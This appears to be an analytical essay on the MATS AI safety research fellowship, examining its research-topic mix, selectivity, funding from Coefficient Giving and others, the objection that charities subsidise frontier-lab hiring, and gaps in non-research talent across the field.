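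A poster session is a poor place to measure depth, though. In summer 2025 it came at the end of a ten-week research phase, before the extension. About 80% of recent applicants for an extension got one. A better test would compare papers from the end of the extension with papers by similar researchers outside MATS.

### What fellows work on

One subject can quickly come to dominate MATS research. About a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 52% of presentations featured interpretability of some kind. The second category is broader, so the real increase may have been smaller than these figures suggest, but MATS thought interpretability had become too dominant. It planned to shift towards other subjects, add mentors in AI governance and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

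*Why I funded PIBBSS* estimates that MATS's technical research is more balanced, with about half basic and half applied. But it counts interpretability and tests of AI models as basic research, along with agent foundations, so a programme could keep an even split while moving almost entirely from theory to experiments. The essay favours MATS's mix overall over that of PIBBSS, which mainly supports speculative basic research, but says the case for PIBBSS is stronger given the research that AI labs already do.

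In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg labelled projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme to see what the field was prioritising. This helps show what fellowships offer newcomers, but totals for all four programmes can't show how concentrated MATS is in particular themes. SPAR, a remote programme that people can join part-time, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 alone, so it could easily dominate the results. Counting streams would also give Anthropic's large group the same weight as a mentor with one fellow. A fair test for MATS would count its fellows separately and track their themes from one cohort to the next.

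A concentration of research in interpretability would not be surprising, because the subject is easy to enter. An older survey of the field, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, called interpretability an excellent way in, with plenty of ready-made projects. It also said, with low confidence, that interpretability probably had enough people already.

Research can change substantially while keeping the same label. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their DeepMind team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical safety problems directly. Nanda offered fellows the same approach in his summer 2026 stream, including simpler methods such as reading a model's written reasoning. A year after the DeepMind announcement, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,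 described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully to work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Critics could see this as more evidence that long-term research is declining, while defenders could reply that senior researchers are adapting as the risks become more urgent.

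## Who gets in, who pays, and the effect on other routes into the field

MATS first took open applications in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who finished every stage, according to figures Kidd gave under *AI safety undervalues founders*. With 98 fellows that summer, the 4.3% rate implies roughly 2,300 applicants. People disagree about whether this competition has produced better fellows.

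### Have the fellows improved?

Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the median fellow had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a programme half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He allowed that recent fellows might be better at machine learning but thought they contributed less to the field than the early fellows did.

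Kidd replied with the acceptance rates and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had all risen consistently. He thought, from his own experience, that the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He conceded that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times but that few fellows had engaged with them.

The acceptance rate can't settle the argument, because it depends on how many people apply as well as how good they are. Kidd reported that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the research talent MATS deployed was growing 1.25-fold. If places grew at that slower rate, the acceptance rate would fall by about 30% a year even if applicants were just as good.

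Habryka treated the falling acceptance rate as part of the problem. As a place at MATS becomes more valuable, he argued, more people want it for its own sake and learn to look like what selectors want, so MATS has to get better at selection just to maintain its standard. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar, and that he had given the acceptance rate for completeness rather than as proof.

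The average mentor rating can rise without any change in the fellows because, as Kidd accepted, more mentors now care mainly about research execution. Suppose mentors who want strategic understanding give a group of fellows 6 out of 10, and mentors who want machine-learning skill give the same group 8. The average is 7 if there are equal numbers of each kind of mentor, and 7.8 if nine in ten want machine-learning skill. Habryka asked whether MATS had individual mentors' ratings over time, which would remove this effect, but MATS doesn't seem to have published any.

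Placements partly reflect how fast employers are hiring. Coding scores are better evidence that fellows improved, but only at coding, where Habryka had already granted that they might have.

One commenter, a fellow in both the fourth cohort (summer 2023) and the eighth (summer 2025), guessed that the quality of fellows had gone down slightly. The fourth cohort had a few people who were more impressive than almost anyone in the eighth, but it also had more "very incompetent people". Most members of the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. The commenter suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power.

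If this account is right, selection has narrowed the range at both ends, roughly as one would expect from a process that relies on coding tests and research experience. Such a process would screen out weak candidates and could also miss unusual ones. Another commenter explained the change in attitudes more simply, saying that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, so fewer were left to apply later.

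People also disagree about whether concern about existential risk is the right thing to look for. The mentor who found most of a recent cohort's posters shallow cared more about whether technical researchers had a desire to understand deeply how intelligence works, but he didn't see much of that desire among MATS fellows either. Habryka said he had been thinking of people he would hire for his own organisation and felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

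### Where the money comes from

MATS, a charity formally called MATS Research, depends on philanthropy. In its latest study of employers' needs, it thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and wrote that it could not run its upcoming programmes without their donations. It was also asking the public to donate towards summer 2026.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, at first supported MATS through another charity, and did so again with the grant *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. It later also recommended grants directly to MATS, including one that Good Ventures lists as *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were Open Philanthropy's main donors.

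| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably November 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | Work with AI Safety Support on MATS |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | The MATS programme |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 |

These awards total about $9.1 million if none replaced another. They are too old to show what MATS receives now, but its costs have certainly risen. In autumn 2026 MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month and allowed each $8,000 a month for computing. At the higher rates for January 2027, 100 fellows on technical tracks could use $1.9 million in stipends and up to $4.8 million in computing over three months. These figures exclude housing, staff and the extension.

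Bergal named MATS first in a list of her Coefficient Giving team's biggest grantees. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, but she didn't say how much went to each grantee.

### The subsidy objection

A commenter in the late-2025 thread wrote that a sceptic could question why charities should fund work that makes hiring easier for "extremely well resourced companies", if MATS mainly recruits and trains machine-learning talent for the labs and money for AI safety is scarce.

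The same commenter thought funders were unlikely to notice the problem. An ordinary startup learns from its customers whether its work is useful, while a safety non-profit learns this mostly from its funders, the labs and what carries prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter argued that the labs largely set that prestige, and that anyone who wants to grow quickly needs Open Philanthropy, whose dominant worldview was "closely related to Anthropic". The commenter added that, until recently, Open Philanthropy's senior staff had often described working at a lab as the best strategic choice.

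Carlsmith's move to Anthropic fits this description. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he had led the team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But one career move is weak evidence of a shared worldview, and Carlsmith openly criticized every lab's plans for superintelligence.

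Kidd agreed that close ties between funders and well-paid lab staff could create an echo chamber. His safeguards for choosing mentors affect what research fellows work on, but leave open why charities, rather than the labs, should pay to train the labs' future staff.

Kidd estimates that about 24% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies or capabilities work at frontier labs, so the objection doesn't apply to most of the money, which trains people who work elsewhere. Whether charities get good value from those who do join labs depends on whether safety work there reduces the danger from AI.

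In March 2026, a commenter expected AI safety to receive far more money soon, much of it from donors connected with Anthropic. That would weaken the complaint that MATS uses up scarce funds, but would give more reason to worry that funders and labs think alike.

### The case for paying for field-building

Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, began with what she called the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. The argument depends on being able to change people's careers on purpose, so her main evidence concerns what had influenced people already in the field.

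In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS.

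The low figure for MATS is only weak evidence against it, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and MATS began in late 2021. But the survey is still far better evidence for field-building in general than for MATS. Bergal also warned that her team had found some respondents through the programmes it was evaluating, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had the funder's grantees in mind.

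The testimonials Bergal collected in 2026 are more informative about MATS. Hobbhahn told her that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop an agenda and found his first colleagues. Adam Kaufman took a job at Redwood Research after doing MATS there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research that he was glad existed. Bergal acknowledged that she had hand-picked the people whose careers she described. Hobbhahn's case is still strong evidence that MATS sometimes makes a large difference, because he named specific things he would have lacked without it.

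Several of these people reached MATS through a university group. Bergal thinks such groups are still extremely neglected relative to their past impact, so even someone who accepts her whole argument could prefer to give the next dollar to them.

Some of her readers doubted that newcomers would have time to become useful. One guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety in the next year would never become as good at research as AI systems. Another commenter replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of starting.

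When recruiting, MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". But the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 described plenty of talented junior researchers and a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire were taking only candidates who needed little supervision.

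This suggests that training more juniors won't relieve the shortage until some of them become senior enough to supervise others. In the meantime, it may only make entry-level jobs more competitive.

Fellowships also have a lot of influence over who gets hired. Employers told Teichman that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them directly, or a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. MATS fellows spend months earning that kind of recommendation. A capable person who narrowly misses a place may find it hard to get such a recommendation elsewhere.

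### What labs already pay for

Anthropic's own fellowship provides some evidence of what labs would fund without MATS. Anthropic announced it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, according to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows had taken part, each with about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. By comparison, fewer than 22% of MATS alumni do safety work across all frontier labs combined.

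The programme covers much the same subjects as the Anthropic stream at MATS. The subsidy objection is strongest in these subjects, because Anthropic has shown that it will pay to train people itself. However, Anthropic does contribute its researchers' time, which employers described as the scarcest resource. MATS lists Anthropic researchers as mentors, including Kyle Fish, who leads the company's work on model welfare.

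A lab also chooses subjects that suit its own plans. The University of Southern California's engineering school listed the tracks of Anthropic's January 2027 programme (USC Viterbi, 2026). Two were for safety and security, but others covered reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, during which experts in fields such as law and philosophy help "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities". A lab has much less reason to pay for research in agent foundations, for government policy staff or for a new organisation that will test its models. If MATS closed, fellows in those areas would probably struggle most to find another sponsor.

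Anthropic and MATS now also run residencies for experienced people. Anthropic pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months. MATS pays $155,000 to $285,000, and competes by offering up to two years of support and more freedom to choose a research agenda.

The MATS Residency also makes the subsidy objection more concrete, because it is open to alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. If charities fund it, they could be paying researchers until a lab can hire them. A defender could answer that these researchers would be doing safety research in the meantime. MATS also asks applicants what they would do without a place, which should help it avoid funding people with equally good options.

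### Moving between programmes

People often describe the smaller programmes as steps on the way to MATS. Kairos, which runs SPAR, outlined a typical path from a BlueDot online course to the ARENA engineering bootcamp, then SPAR, then MATS.

Clay's data suggests that most MATS fellows have not done another fellowship first. Of the 218 MATS participants and alumni in his dataset, 33 (15.1%) had done one before MATS and 15 (6.9%) did one afterwards. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done another fellowship before and 20.2% did one afterwards, so MATS tends to come later in people's careers than ERA does.

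Clay found only 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Some people probably leave short or part-time courses off their profiles, so the true numbers may be higher. His data also mixes recent fellows with people who joined MATS when there were fewer other programmes to attend.

These figures don't show whether MATS weakens the other routes by attracting their best applicants or strengthens them by giving their graduates a next step. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the alternatives, including BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and university groups, so the balance between routes depends heavily on its judgement.

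### The shortage of people who don't do research

Kairos argued in April 2026 that the system pushes people too strongly towards research. It estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would take around 300. An ambitious newcomer who would make a good manager or operations lead can see a clear path into research but hardly any into other jobs. Kairos thought many such people become researchers even when the work doesn't suit them.

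Employers told Kairos that the hardest roles to fill were generalists, founders, communications staff and senior operations people. A research vacancy might attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applicants but at most five who met the basic requirements. Kairos also believed that the field was gaining less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%.

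Kairos had a stake in the argument because it was announcing a three-month programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, with the research centre Constellation. Its evidence was mostly conversations with about 30 senior leaders. This evidence is stronger for the existence of a shortage than for the claim that research fellowships caused it, because nobody knows how many fellows would otherwise have gone into management. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two new programmes that came out of the residency, one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy.

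Teichman's interviews partly support Kairos. Employers still mostly wanted Iterators for technical research, but they reported growing demand for Amplifiers to manage projects. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experimental work. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

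The shortage has also affected MATS's own hiring. A commenter from Redwood told Kidd that jobs at MATS are less prestigious and harder to fill because people in AI safety undervalue work that multiplies the efforts of others. Kidd's original post had made much the same argument about founders and field-builders in general.

The Founding & Field-Building track that MATS added in autumn 2026 is a partial response, as is its Residency track for people starting new organisations or research agendas. Neither is mainly for the programme managers and operations staff whom employers also struggle to find. Nanda had warned in the thread against loudly encouraging junior people to found organisations, because founders constantly face hard judgements with no mentor to defer to. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced founder. The Residency track partly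 addresses this concern by requiring at least one member of each team to show research experience or ability. The first fellows on the Founding & Field-Building track finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know what they will build.
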